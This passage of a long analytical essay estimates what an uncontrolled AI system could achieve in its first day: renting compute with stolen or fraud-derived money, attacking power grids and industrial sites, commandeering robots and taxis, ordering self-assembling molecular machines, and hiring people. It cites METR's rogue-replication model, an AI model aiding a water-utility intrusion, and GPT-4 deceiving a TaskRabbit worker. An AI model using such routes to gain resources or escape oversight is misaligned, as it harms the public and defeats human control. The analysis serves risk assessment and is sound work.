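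Sellers who accept bitcoin can be paid directly, but most large suppliers want a bank transfer or a card, and exchanges can freeze coins they recognize as stolen. The bitcoin transfers settled faster than those in the Bangladesh theft, and nearly all of the attempted sum got through. In both cases, turning the proceeds into something widely accepted took days or weeks.

### What $1 million rents for a day

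For an AI system, the most useful purchase might be computing power. The number of chips it can rent is

n = the smallest of B / (h × p), Q and F

where B is the budget, h the number of hours, p the price per chip-hour, Q the number of chips that providers allow the customer to use, and F the number that are free to rent. The table shows the first of these terms for $1 million and 24 hours. In 2025, many providers charged roughly $2 to $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. Prices depend on the seller and the contract and can change within weeks, so the last row allows for a tight market. The larger Qwen model from Palisade's experiments needs two of these chips, and a one-terabyte model needs two full servers, or 16.

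| Price per chip-hour | Chips for 24 hours | Copies of the larger Qwen model | Copies of a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20,833 | 10,416 | 1,302 |
| $3 | 13,889 | 6,944 | 868 |
| $6 | 6,944 | 3,472 | 434 |

A new customer probably could not get nearly that many at once. Cloud companies set a limit, or *quota*, on how much each account can use. At Amazon, a new account's quota for servers with the most powerful AI chips has commonly been zero, and the customer must ask for an increase. When Amazon introduced short-term reservations for H100s in 2023, a customer could reserve at most 64 servers, or 512 chips, at a time, and only if they were available.

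With Q at 512 chips and a price of $3 per chip-hour, the system could spend only $36,864 in 24 hours and would need 27 days to spend its million. It could run 256 copies of the larger Qwen model or 32 copies of the one-terabyte model. Ten providers with the same limit would allow 5,120 chips, but each might want to check the customer's identity, company and means of payment. The system could start with whichever provider answered first, but it would reach its full size only when the last one did.

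Cloud companies often bill customers after use, so credit limits also matter. A customer with a good payment history can run up a large bill before paying anything, but a provider may ask a new customer to pay in advance or may limit their spending until the first bills have cleared. These measures protect the provider from fraud, but they also delay new customers who have the money to pay.

The number of free chips, F, is harder to estimate. AI companies reserve many of the largest clusters for months or years, and a chip under contract is unavailable even if a website lists its price. In the strong market of 2026, a one-day customer would probably have to rent small groups of chips from several sellers. These could run thousands of copies of a small model, but not a model that needs many linked chips in one place. An order for 14,000 chips would also raise the price of the remaining chips.

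An agent with access to an established company's account could avoid most of these limits. If the account already had a quota of 5,000 chips and permission to pay later, the agent could start all 5,000 within minutes, provided they were available. That account would be worth more on the first day than $1 million in a new bank account.

### The Omega Team's million dollars a day

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about an AI system that has to earn its own computing budget. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a company, builds a system called Prometheus and has it do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online work. Every dollar the team spends on cloud computing brings in more than two, and customers usually pay after about eight hours, so the team can double its money every eight hours. Growth stops at about $1 million a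 day, because the team finds it cannot earn more without attracting attention.

Under the growth formula, the team doubles its money three times a day, so $10,000 would become $80,000 after 24 hours. The team would reach the ceiling of $1 million a day once it had about $333,000 in circulation at the start of each cycle, assuming it took out the profit from then on. That would take a little over 40 hours starting from $10,000, or about 14 hours starting from $100,000. Once earnings reach the ceiling, a more intelligent system would earn no more in the same market, so the team moves on to making films and other media.

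The weakest assumption is that customers pay in eight hours. If they took three days, the team could not reinvest anything on the first day. It would need about $3 million in circulation to earn $1 million a day, and growing to that from $10,000 would take about 25 days. The team also spends months preparing thousands of accounts under invented names, which gives it a large reach from the start. An AI system without human helpers would need to find other people or accounts to receive the money.

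Tegmark's ceiling is a detail in a story and isn't derived from market data. The idea behind it is sound, since sellers in a market for small tasks can earn only what customers want to spend. If anything, the ceiling should be lower now, because the Omega Team in the story has the only system that can do the work. In 2026, customers can buy similar work directly from AI companies, often for very little, and a newcomer would have to compete with those prices.

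### METR's rogue replication estimate

METR published a more systematic estimate, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. It considered AI agents that nobody controls and that earn money, rent or buy chips, and use them to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. One possible source of income it considered was a common fraud in which criminals trick businesses into sending them payments. METR estimated that a five percent share of the proceeds would be hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

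The FBI counted $2.9 billion in reported losses from this fraud in 2023, though the true total is probably higher because many victims never report. Five percent of the reported losses is $145 million a year, or about $400,000 a day. At $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 5,500 chips running continuously, enough for 2,750 copies of the larger Qwen model. This supports the lower end of METR's range. Matching millions of workers would require far more income, or chips that each do the work of hundreds of people.

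The five percent share is an assumption about a population that has already grown, so it is little help in estimating what could happen on the first day. A new group of agents would start with no income and would have to wait for victims to pay and for banks to release the money. Banks can also block a payment if the victim reports it quickly. The FBI's recovery team froze 71 percent of the money in the cases it handled in 2023. Victims had reported most of those cases promptly, so the share for all fraud is surely lower. But a rapid increase in fraud would also give banks more reason to delay unusual payments.

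Palisade's experiments have made METR's assumption that agents could copy themselves much more plausible than it was in 2024, although the targets were easy. The assumptions about money have been tested less. In the 2026 copying experiments, the researchers supplied the machines, so no agent had to pay for the chips it ran on.

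## The attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the control of physical equipment

Physical equipment is much less uniform than the SWIFT orders banks use. A hacker who has learned to write a SWIFT order at one bank can write the same kind of order at thousands of others, but someone who can open a switch at one electrical substation may be unable to do anything at the next, which may use different machines and software. The best-documented computer attacks on physical equipment caused two power cuts in Ukraine, in December 2015 and December 2016. Both times the intruders had been in the companies' networks for months, and crews restored the power within hours.

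### The two outages

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and disconnected their substations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American power industry's threat-sharing center (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, calls these the first publicly acknowledged cyber attacks to cause power cuts. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, blames Russian state hackers. It reports that the attacks came within 30 minutes of each other and that several people operated the switches remotely.

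The 2016 attack hit a single substation in the national transmission network. This time a program called Industroyer sent the commands. The table draws mainly on two studies from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Both are titled *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), one on the first attack and the other on the second.

| | December 2015 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Three regional distribution companies | One transmission substation near Kyiv |
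| Extent | About 225,000 customers | About a fifth of Kyiv's consumption |
| Time without power | Three to six hours | Just over an hour |
| Time since first likely access | 9 to 19 months | About 10 months |
| Restoration | By hand | By hand |

All the accounts of the 2015 attack agree that it affected 225,000 customers, but they are not independent. CISA's team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organizations but could not examine the technical evidence, and the later studies build on its account. An early figure of 80,000 covered only one of the three companies. The number of substations is less certain. E-ISAC and SANS give at least 27 and suspect the true number is higher. It must be, because one company alone reported 30. Idaho National Laboratory gives more than 50.

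The preparation time depends on which early intrusion counts as the start. Idaho National Laboratory dates the start to May 2014. E-ISAC and SANS begin their timeline in March 2015 and are confident only that the intruders had access for more than six months. The 2016 figure for Kyiv's consumption comes from *Industroyer*, a case summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center.

### Restoring power by hand

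In 2015 the intruders also erased computers and ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not switch the power back on remotely. The companies sent engineers to the substations to close the switches by hand, and everyone had electricity again within six hours.

That is much faster than the recovery from the CrowdStrike outage, which also required people to visit machines, because each visit achieved more. With 225,000 customers and about 50 substations, each visit restored power to about 4,500 customers, whereas an airline technician repaired one computer at a time.

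The time that manual restoration takes is roughly

H = S × v / c

where S is the number of sites, v the hours per visit including travel, and c the number of crews. If a company has 25 crews and each visit takes two hours, 50 substations take four hours. The same crews would need 40 hours for 500 substations. (The number of crews and the length of a visit are guesses.) Manual operation therefore protects well against an attack on a few dozen sites and less well against a much larger one. It also requires staff who still know how to run the equipment without computers, and equipment that has a handle.

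Remote control took far longer to return than electricity did. More than two months after the attack, the three companies were still running their substations by hand. This was expensive and awkward, but it also kept outsiders from operating the switches remotely.

### Why access differs from effect

An *industrial control system* is the set of computers and networks that monitors and controls a physical process. Sensors measure quantities such as voltage, pressure or temperature. Controllers, which are small computers near the equipment, open and close valves or switches in response. Operators, often many kilometers away, watch the process on screens and can also send commands. In a power grid, many of these commands go to circuit breakers, the large switches that cut or restore the current.

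An intruder has access once the equipment accepts a command, but has to understand the control system to get a particular effect. The three Ukrainian companies used three different control systems, and the attackers had to learn each one. *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, a retrospective by the industrial security company Dragos, describes six months in which the attackers studied how the operators worked.

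An attacker also has to understand the physical process. A command to open breaker 12 may black out a hospital at one site and have no effect at another, where a second line takes over the load. In a chemical plant, the result of closing a valve can depend on what is in the pipe that day.

Safety devices operate without commands from the control room. A protective relay measures the current on its line and opens the breaker if the current becomes dangerous. Many boilers have a spring-operated relief valve that contains no software. To destroy equipment, an attacker usually has to defeat such devices as well as send the harmful command.

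Other equipment cannot receive outside commands because it isn't connected to a network, or because its connection only carries data outward. CISA recommends both arrangements for control systems. It also warns that companies often forget connections they once installed, so an owner may wrongly believe that a site is isolated.

The 2016 attack is the clearest case of attackers gaining access without achieving the effect they intended. According to SecurityWeek, the Dragos researcher Joe Slowik concluded that the attackers had wanted a wider outage and physical destruction. In Idaho National Laboratory's reconstruction, they cut the power, blinded the operators and tried to disable four protective relays, probably so that the grid would be in an unsafe state when crews restored it by hand. The crews still restored power in just over an hour. The attackers' intentions are inferred from their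 software, but that software was built to do much more damage than it did.

### What standard protocols change

Industroyer could send commands in several protocols that grid equipment uses in many countries. A program that follows such a protocol can send valid commands to breakers from any manufacturer that supports it, so its developers don't have to rewrite it for each brand. In *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a paper titled with another name for Industroyer, Dragos warned that the malware was a framework for attacking grids outside Ukraine too.

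A shared protocol helps an intruder only by making unfamiliar equipment easier to operate. The intruder still has to reach the network, find out what each numbered switch does at that site, and deal with the relays.

An intruder needs far less knowledge of the process to turn everything off than to make a machine produce something or break in a chosen way. Almost all equipment has some way to stop, and an intruder can try to open every breaker without knowing which street each one serves. A blackout is therefore among the easiest physical effects to cause, and it is usually among the easiest to reverse.

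The barriers are also lower where one manufacturer manages many identical devices through a single online service, as is common with home solar equipment and car chargers. Whoever controls that service is in a position like CrowdStrike's and does not have to study the devices at each site separately.

### AI systems and industrial sites

The UK's AI Security Institute has built a test called Cooling Tower, set in a simulated industrial site. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on a control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the test in April 2026, but it got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's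 GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 percent. The same version completed the institute's simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts.

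This result is the most direct evidence that an AI system can attack an industrial site without months of study, but the test was easier than a real attack. The institute gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody defended the site, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A simulation also leaves out corroded valves, wrong labels and undocumented repairs, which an intruder at a real plant would have to discover.

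A low success rate would hinder a system less if its aim did not depend on hitting a particular site. If it tried 1,000 poorly protected sites and succeeded at one in a hundred, it would affect ten. At the same rate, a system that needed one particular power station would have a one percent chance of success, and a failed attempt might alert the staff.

Outside the laboratory, the closest case so far is an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in January 2026, part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organizations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as carrying out most of the technical work for a human attacker. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), an alert from the water industry's security center, reports that Claude identified a control-system interface as a valuable target without being asked to look for one.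 Its attempts to log in failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the AI models invented no new techniques against industrial systems.

AI already shortens part of the preparation. It can read manuals, recognize equipment and write software much faster than people can, and in Mexico it meant the attacker did not have to know what a control interface looks like. It is hard to tell from the Ukrainian cases how much this reduces the total preparation time, because the intruders were not working for all of the months that passed. They may have been busy elsewhere or waiting for winter.

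The second attack gives a better idea of the minimum time needed. Idaho National Laboratory dates the final push from the office network towards the substation to 1 December 2016, 16 days before the outage. Suppose that 15 of those days were spent reading, planning and programming, and one waiting for things in the physical world, such as an operator's shift. An AI system that did the mental work ten times as fast would need two and a half days, and one that did it a hundred times as fast would need a little over one day, nearly all of it waiting. The 16 days don't include writing Industroyer, which probably took much longer.

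Testing may be the hardest step to shorten. E-ISAC and SANS have high confidence that the 2015 attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. An AI system could use a simulation if it had an accurate one. Otherwise it would have to obtain the equipment or try its commands for the first time on the real site, where many might fail.

### Robots and vehicles

Machines that move could in principle do a wider range of things than fixed equipment such as power stations and water plants, so their number matters. The estimates below for autumn 2026 are rough.

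| Machines | Estimated number | Usual source of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | A little over 5 million | A controller inside the factory |
| Humanoid robots | Several tens of thousands | On-board software, often with a wireless link |
| Driverless taxis | About 10,000 | On-board software, with a constant link to the operator |

The first row starts from the International Federation of Robotics' count of about 4.66 million industrial robots in 2024 and assumes that growth continued at about 9 percent a year. Market researchers estimate that roughly 13,000 to 18,000 humanoid robots were shipped in 2025, and production has grown since. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had about 3,000 cars at the start of 2026, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide in China had around 1,000 each. All four companies were expanding quickly.

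Most industrial robots take no instructions from outside the factory, although some owners connect them to the manufacturer for maintenance. If one percent could receive outside commands, that would be about 50,000 robots. Each is normally bolted to the floor and can reach a few meters with whatever tool is attached. A hijacked welding robot could ruin car bodies or injure someone inside its safety fence, but it could not make a different product without new parts and fixtures.

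Humanoid robots are easier to reach and can walk, but their batteries typically last about two hours, which gives them a range of about 8 kilometers at 4 kilometers per hour. Many models then need a person to recharge them or change the battery. A large share are in research laboratories and demonstrations, where someone would notice one leaving.

Driverless taxis have the best connections and the longest range, but directing one usually means giving it a destination. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the car and can suggest a path, while the onboard software does the driving. Dependence on remote staff can stop a fleet. When a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at once that replies came late and cars blocked the streets.

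Anyone with an account and some money can also send a driverless taxi to an address. An AI system could do this legally within minutes, though it would need a person at each end to load and unload any cargo.

Ordinary internet-connected cars are far more numerous, in the tens of millions at least. Their owners' apps can typically unlock or locate them but not drive them. A harmful update sent through a manufacturer's update channel could disable a great many cars, though the update often isn't installed until the owner agrees and parks the car.

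By these estimates, the world probably has fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and driverless taxis combined. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed about 85 times that many computers.

### A first day without preparation

An AI system with no prior knowledge of any site and no special access could probably still do some physical harm on its first day. It could switch off or misadjust poorly protected equipment exposed to the internet, most likely at small sites such as local water works. It could stop factories and ports without controlling their machinery by disabling the computers that handle orders and cargo, as NotPetya did. It could also persuade people to operate equipment for it, which avoids most technical barriers but depends on their cooperation.

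An AI system acting on its first day very probably could not black out a whole country for days, destroy large generators at many sites, or turn the world's robots into a workforce. The limit on robots is the most certain, because it follows from how many robots exist and how they are built. The evidence for the other two limits comes from a handful of attacks by people, and the results from Cooling Tower suggest that AI systems will need less preparation than those people did. A region with few repair crews could also stay without power much longer than Ukraine did after an attack of the same size.

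An AI system could act much faster if it already had access to a grid's controls. Suppose a grid company uses an AI agent to plan maintenance and has given it the network diagrams, years of operating records and permission to switch breakers. The agent would have learned how the grid operates through its ordinary work. If it exceeded its permissions, it could cause an outage within minutes, and the company's engineers would still have to drive to the substations to restore power.

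## The mail-order laboratory argument and the pace of physical experiments

A power grid or a factory robot can do only what its builders designed it to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a very capable AI system would not depend on such equipment for long, because it could design its own and order the first parts by email. He made this case in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and estimated that the process would take about a week.

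### The argument step by step

The first premise is that an AI system could think far faster than people. Yudkowsky imagines it thinking a million times faster, so that a year of thought takes about 32 seconds. The second is that, without a laboratory of its own, the system could design proteins that assemble themselves into a working machine. (Proteins are the large molecules that carry out most functions in living cells.) The third is that commercial laboratories make custom molecules for anyone who sends an order, sometimes within 72 hours. The fourth is that the system could use payment, blackmail or deception to get at least one person to receive the parcels and mix the contents.

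The first machine would be crude, but each machine would build a better one. The end point is molecular nanotechnology, machines that can assemble objects from individual atoms and copy themselves. Nobody has built such machines. Yudkowsky calls this kind of capability "rapid infrastructure", meaning the ability to change the physical world on a large scale very quickly. An AI system that had it would no longer have to wait for human factories, couriers or laboratories.

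Yudkowsky presents the plan as his own speculation. At a millionfold speed-up, a week contains about 19,000 years of thought, so he expects the AI system would find something better. This makes the argument harder to refute, because showing that one step fails rules out only that plan. But any physical steps in another plan would also take time.

Even if every premise of the argument holds, the AI would have placed its order by the end of the first day but received nothing. In a faster version, which Kevin Kelly quotes and criticizes, the parts arrive after two days.

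### How much thinking fits into a day

The argument for the first premise compares transistors with neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural signal, it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that existing hardware allows this speed in principle, not that any present AI system reaches it.

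Present models are much slower, mainly because of memory. To produce each token, the chips normally have to read all the weights the model uses for it. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so a model that uses 100 gigabytes of weights per token can produce at most about 33 tokens per second in a single sequence. Eight chips working together could reach about 270. People speak at about three tokens per second, so the model is roughly 10 to 90 times as fast as speech. Speech is a poor measure of thought, but this range is close to Amodei's assumption that powerful AI would work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

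| Speed compared with a person | Thinking time in 24 hours | Thinking time during a 72-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 days | 30 days |
| 100 times | 100 days | 300 days |
| 10,000 times | 27 years | 82 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 2,700 years | 8,200 years |

An AI system can also do more thinking by running more copies. If 30,000 agents run for 24 hours, they work for 720,000 hours, or 82 agent-years. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 360 years to work that many hours. In the table, a single mind at 10,000 times human speed also does 82 years of thinking during a 72-hour wait, but it thinks continuously, so every idea can build on the one before.

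The agents' 82 years consist of 30,000 separate days. If a share s of a project has to be done in sequence, and n agents divide the rest, the project takes

T = W × (s + (1 − s) / n)

where W is the time that one agent would need alone. With W at 82 years and nothing in sequence, 30,000 agents finish in a day. If just one percent of the work is sequential, that part alone takes 300 days, and adding agents does not shorten it. To finish within two days, the sequential part can be at most about one day of work in 82 years.

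Large numbers of agents are therefore best at work that divides easily, such as reading a million papers or checking a million candidate designs. Inventing a new kind of machine probably requires long chains of steps, each depending on the one before. Yudkowsky's first premise applies to such work only if each mind is very fast, and 2026 hardware makes a speed-up of tens or hundreds of times much more plausible than one of a million times.

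### Computing the answer instead of testing it

The second premise is the most disputed. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a molecule, so a computer could in principle predict what any molecule will do. The trouble is the cost. An exact description of N electrons, on a grid with K points in each direction, needs

K^(3N)

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With ten grid points in each direction, their description takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

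Scientists therefore use approximations, which give up some accuracy. The computing time for one common method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate method it grows with the fourth power. If a computer needs one minute for 100 electrons with either method, in 24 hours it could handle about 1,100 electrons with the faster method and about 600 with the more accurate one. A computer a million times as powerful could handle about 113,000 and 19,500 in the same time.

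A typical protein has around 20,000 electrons, not counting the surrounding water. Each calculation describes only one arrangement of the atoms at one instant, so simulating a machine with moving parts takes many calculations. More computing power helps, but far less than one might expect, and an AI system on its first day has only the chips it can already access.

A system can sometimes avoid the calculation by learning from examples. In 2008, critics could reasonably doubt that any AI would predict how proteins fold. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so for most single proteins without solving the equation, often with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement. This success supports Yudkowsky's side, but AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over roughly fifty years. Nobody has comparable data for artificial molecular machines that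 build other machines, because no such machines exist. A protein's shape is also not enough to predict how well it will work alongside a dozen others.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses biology to argue that advanced nanotechnology is possible. Cells already contain tiny motors and a general-purpose assembly line for proteins, and evolution produced them by accident, without planning ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an intelligent designer could make better machines much faster. Better machines are probably possible, but evolution involved testing at every step, so cells are no evidence that anyone could produce such a machine without tests.

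### Kelly's objection and the reply to it

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, answered the mail-order scenario in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). He argues that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He uses *thinkism* to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody can learn how cells age by reading everything written so far, he argues, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a smarter experimenter cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run faster than life, but somebody has to check them against living things, which still takes as long as the biology does. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that intelligence cannot replace experience or creativity either.

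Kelly's examples favor his conclusion. Curing cancer and extending life require long observation of human bodies, while Yudkowsky's plan needs only one small device to work. Kelly also goes too far in saying that there would be no instant discoveries even within a year. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) shares his doubts about rapid change, noting that some physical knowledge is missing from the internet and that everything people must do is slow. Yet it expects AI to find many insights in the existing scientific literature without new research, for example by noticing that a drug that failed against one illness might help with another.

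A case from Imperial College London in 2025 supports both points. Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, took two days to arrive at an explanation that microbiologists there had spent years establishing and had not yet published, though the group's earlier papers gave it some help. It was only because the researchers had already done the experiments that they knew its top suggestion was right.

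Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of Kelly's objection. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes. Very fast thinkers would likewise spend most of their time waiting for experimental results.

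They reply that such thinkers would look for ways to shorten the wait. Old data might already answer the question. Einstein's theory of gravity, for instance, explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful physicists had good reason to believe it before the eclipse measurements of 1919. The thinkers could also replace a slow test with a quick one, run many unreliable tests side by side, combine several tests in one, or build a device that works whichever theory is true.

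The Einstein example is weaker than it looks because the behavior of proteins in water, unlike a planet's orbit, is too complex for a person to calculate with a pen. The reply's other example, the Human Genome Project, finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and did most of the mapping in its last two years, with better methods and machines. It shows how much people can speed up laboratory work once they focus on the bottleneck, but the fast phase still took two years.

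Much of this disagreement comes down to the number of rounds. If each round of experiments depends on the results of the last, the total time is

T = D + m × c

where D is the time spent thinking, m the number of rounds and c the time per round. With five-day rounds, a project that needs 100 of them takes 500 days. A better theory that cuts the number to five brings this down to 25 days, even if thinking takes no time at all. Yudkowsky's week leaves room for one round, so the first design has to work.

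An AI system could improve its odds by ordering many designs at once. If each has a one percent chance of working, 300 designs give a 95 percent chance that at least one does. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, the same odds require 30,000 designs. This helps with the first machine but not with later stages, because the first machine has to build the second. Every stage that needs testing adds at least one more round.

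### Ordering, shipping and screening

The 72-hour turnaround in the third premise was at the fast end of the market in 2008 and is still fast. Suppliers make simple, standard items in a few working days. Larger or unusual orders commonly take one to several weeks, and some fail and have to be made again. Couriers deliver overnight within many countries, but an international parcel can take several days and may wait at customs. Weekends and holidays add further delay, as they did in the Bangladesh Bank theft.

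A new buyer also usually has to open an account with the supplier, and many suppliers check both the order and the buyer, then pass anything doubtful to an employee. These checks differ between companies and countries, so screening is better described as an uncertain delay than as a fixed barrier.

The times below are illustrative. The first column assumes everything goes well, and the second is closer to what a new customer could expect.

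| Step | Everything goes well | More typical |
|---|---|---|
| Account, payment and checks | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Production | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Shipping | 16 hours | 3 days |
| Preparation by a hired person | 4 hours | 1 day |
| Total | just under 4 days | 20 days |

Thinking a million times as fast would save no time here unless the system found a different route. An established customer account would help only with the first row. Stock already in the laboratory would remove the second and third rows, so an AI system working in a laboratory begins its first day with a considerable advantage.

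A parcel might also hold only a millionth of a gram of the useful material. If the material cannot copy itself, the AI system has only that amount to work with. If it can, the small starting amount matters little, since it takes about 40 doublings to get from a millionth of a gram to a tonne. At one doubling every eight hours, that is a little over 13 days.

### Amodei's list

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) treats intelligence as one input among several and names five factors that limit its usefulness when there is plenty of it. Things in the outside world, including cells, animals, machines and people, operate at their own speeds. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent observer can predict them only a little further ahead than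 a person can. Laws, habits and public opposition hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power. Finally, some things are physically impossible.

Amodei estimates that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. At that rate, the first 24 hours would bring about ten days of ordinary progress. The figure is a guess, and Amodei has a company to promote. But he bases it on the same two factors that Yudkowsky and Kelly argue about, fast thought and slow experiments, and it falls between their positions.

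In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei focuses more on danger. He imagines 50 million AI geniuses working at ten times human speed, and considers the objection that they would have no bodies. He replies that they could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. This is compatible with the earlier list, since getting a person to follow an instruction may take only a message, not the many rounds of experiments that a research program needs.

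### Laboratories that AI systems direct

Since 2023, several groups have connected AI systems to real experiments, so cycle times can now be measured. An early example, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used robots to mix and heat powders and software to choose what to try next. In 17 days of continuous operation in 2023, it tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and reported making 41 of 58 target materials. Other chemists disputed whether the materials were really new, partly because the automatic analysis had misread some results.

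FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, reported in May 2025 that its system Robin had proposed an existing drug as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin chose the hypotheses, planned the experiments and analyzed the data, while people did all the lab work. Going from first idea to finished paper took about two and a half months, which is quick for such research.

The largest example is an experiment that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026. GPT-5 designed experiments to find a cheaper way to make a protein, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell to 40 percent below the best earlier result. GPT-5 needed three rounds and about two months to beat that result, or roughly 20 days per round. People still prepared and loaded materials,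 improved the procedures and supervised the work.

Reactions of this kind finish within hours, so the chemistry probably accounts for only a small part of those 20 days. Better robots and supplies kept in stock could shorten the rest a good deal. If a round took six hours, an AI system could complete four on its first day, whereas at the actual project's pace it would not finish one.

Engineers have also begun to shorten the rounds. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described a chemical laboratory that takes a reading every half second while a reaction flows through a tube. Earlier systems waited up to an hour for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new method collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of improvement, and it works best when the reaction itself is quick.

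All these projects improved or searched among things scientists already roughly understood. None produced a new kind of machine that worked the first time. They are good evidence that AI can run thousands of experiments in parallel, but weaker evidence that it can succeed without several rounds of experiments.

### Hiring people to do the work

Yudkowsky's fourth premise is the easiest to accept. In a 2023 test, GPT-4, with help from researchers, got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that people working under AI direction will be the first stage of any rapid physical expansion, before robots take over.

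Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through a marketplace called RentAHuman. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and an agent can search the listings, book someone and pay in cryptocurrency without a human client taking part. The tasks include collecting parcels, taking photographs and attending events. Within days of its launch, the site claimed tens of thousands of sign-ups, but fewer than a hundred agents had connected. A *Wired* reporter who offered his services found mostly publicity work for AI startups, so people rather than agents had probably set up many of the tasks.

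Hired help is fast enough for simple errands on a first day, since a courier in a large city can often collect something within the hour. If an AI system paid 1,000 people $40 each for two hours of work, it would get 2,000 hours of labor for $40,000, about as many hours as one full-time employee works in a year. The 30,000 agents in the earlier example do 360 times as many hours of thinking in the same day. Few of the 1,000 people would have laboratory training, and those who did would need a laboratory, materials and a reason to trust the client.

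Each of them can also refuse, ask questions, misunderstand the task or fail to turn up. An early RentAHuman listing offered $40 for picking up a package from a post office in San Francisco. According to press reports, 30 people applied, but the task was still open after two days.

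## The Colossus data center and the time it takes to build new capacity

The people an AI system hires on its first day can work only with equipment that already exists. New chips, power supplies and machines take much longer than a day to obtain, even for a rich company working quickly. In 2024, xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into Colossus, a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Fortune (2024) quoted Musk as writing, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days." That was extraordinarily fast for the industry, but far too slow to add capacity on an AI system's first day.

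### How xAI built Colossus

*Colossus 1*, a timeline by the research organization Epoch AI, largely supports Musk's figure. Epoch AI tracks data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. It dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site, and lists 25,000 chips in operation by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, 131 days after the start. Satellite images can't show whether chips inside a building are running, so the end date depends partly on what the company said.

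The 122 days do not include the earlier construction of the building and its electricity supply. The first quotes Musk received for a new data center were 18 to 24 months, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, an article on a vendor's blog. xAI avoided most of that time by using a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020. It had plenty of floor space and a 15-megawatt electricity supply.

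That supply was far too small, since Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 chips and their servers needed 139 megawatts. Converge Digest's *xAI activates Project Colossus in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* describes a plan for 50 megawatts from the grid by August 2024 and 150 later. Even if the grid delivered the 50 on time, xAI needed at least another 89 megawatts to run every chip at full power, not counting cooling. It brought in mobile gas generators, and the first arrived about four months before the opening, according to the energy data company Cleanview. By May 2025, the grid was supplying 150 megawatts and xAI had asked for another 150.

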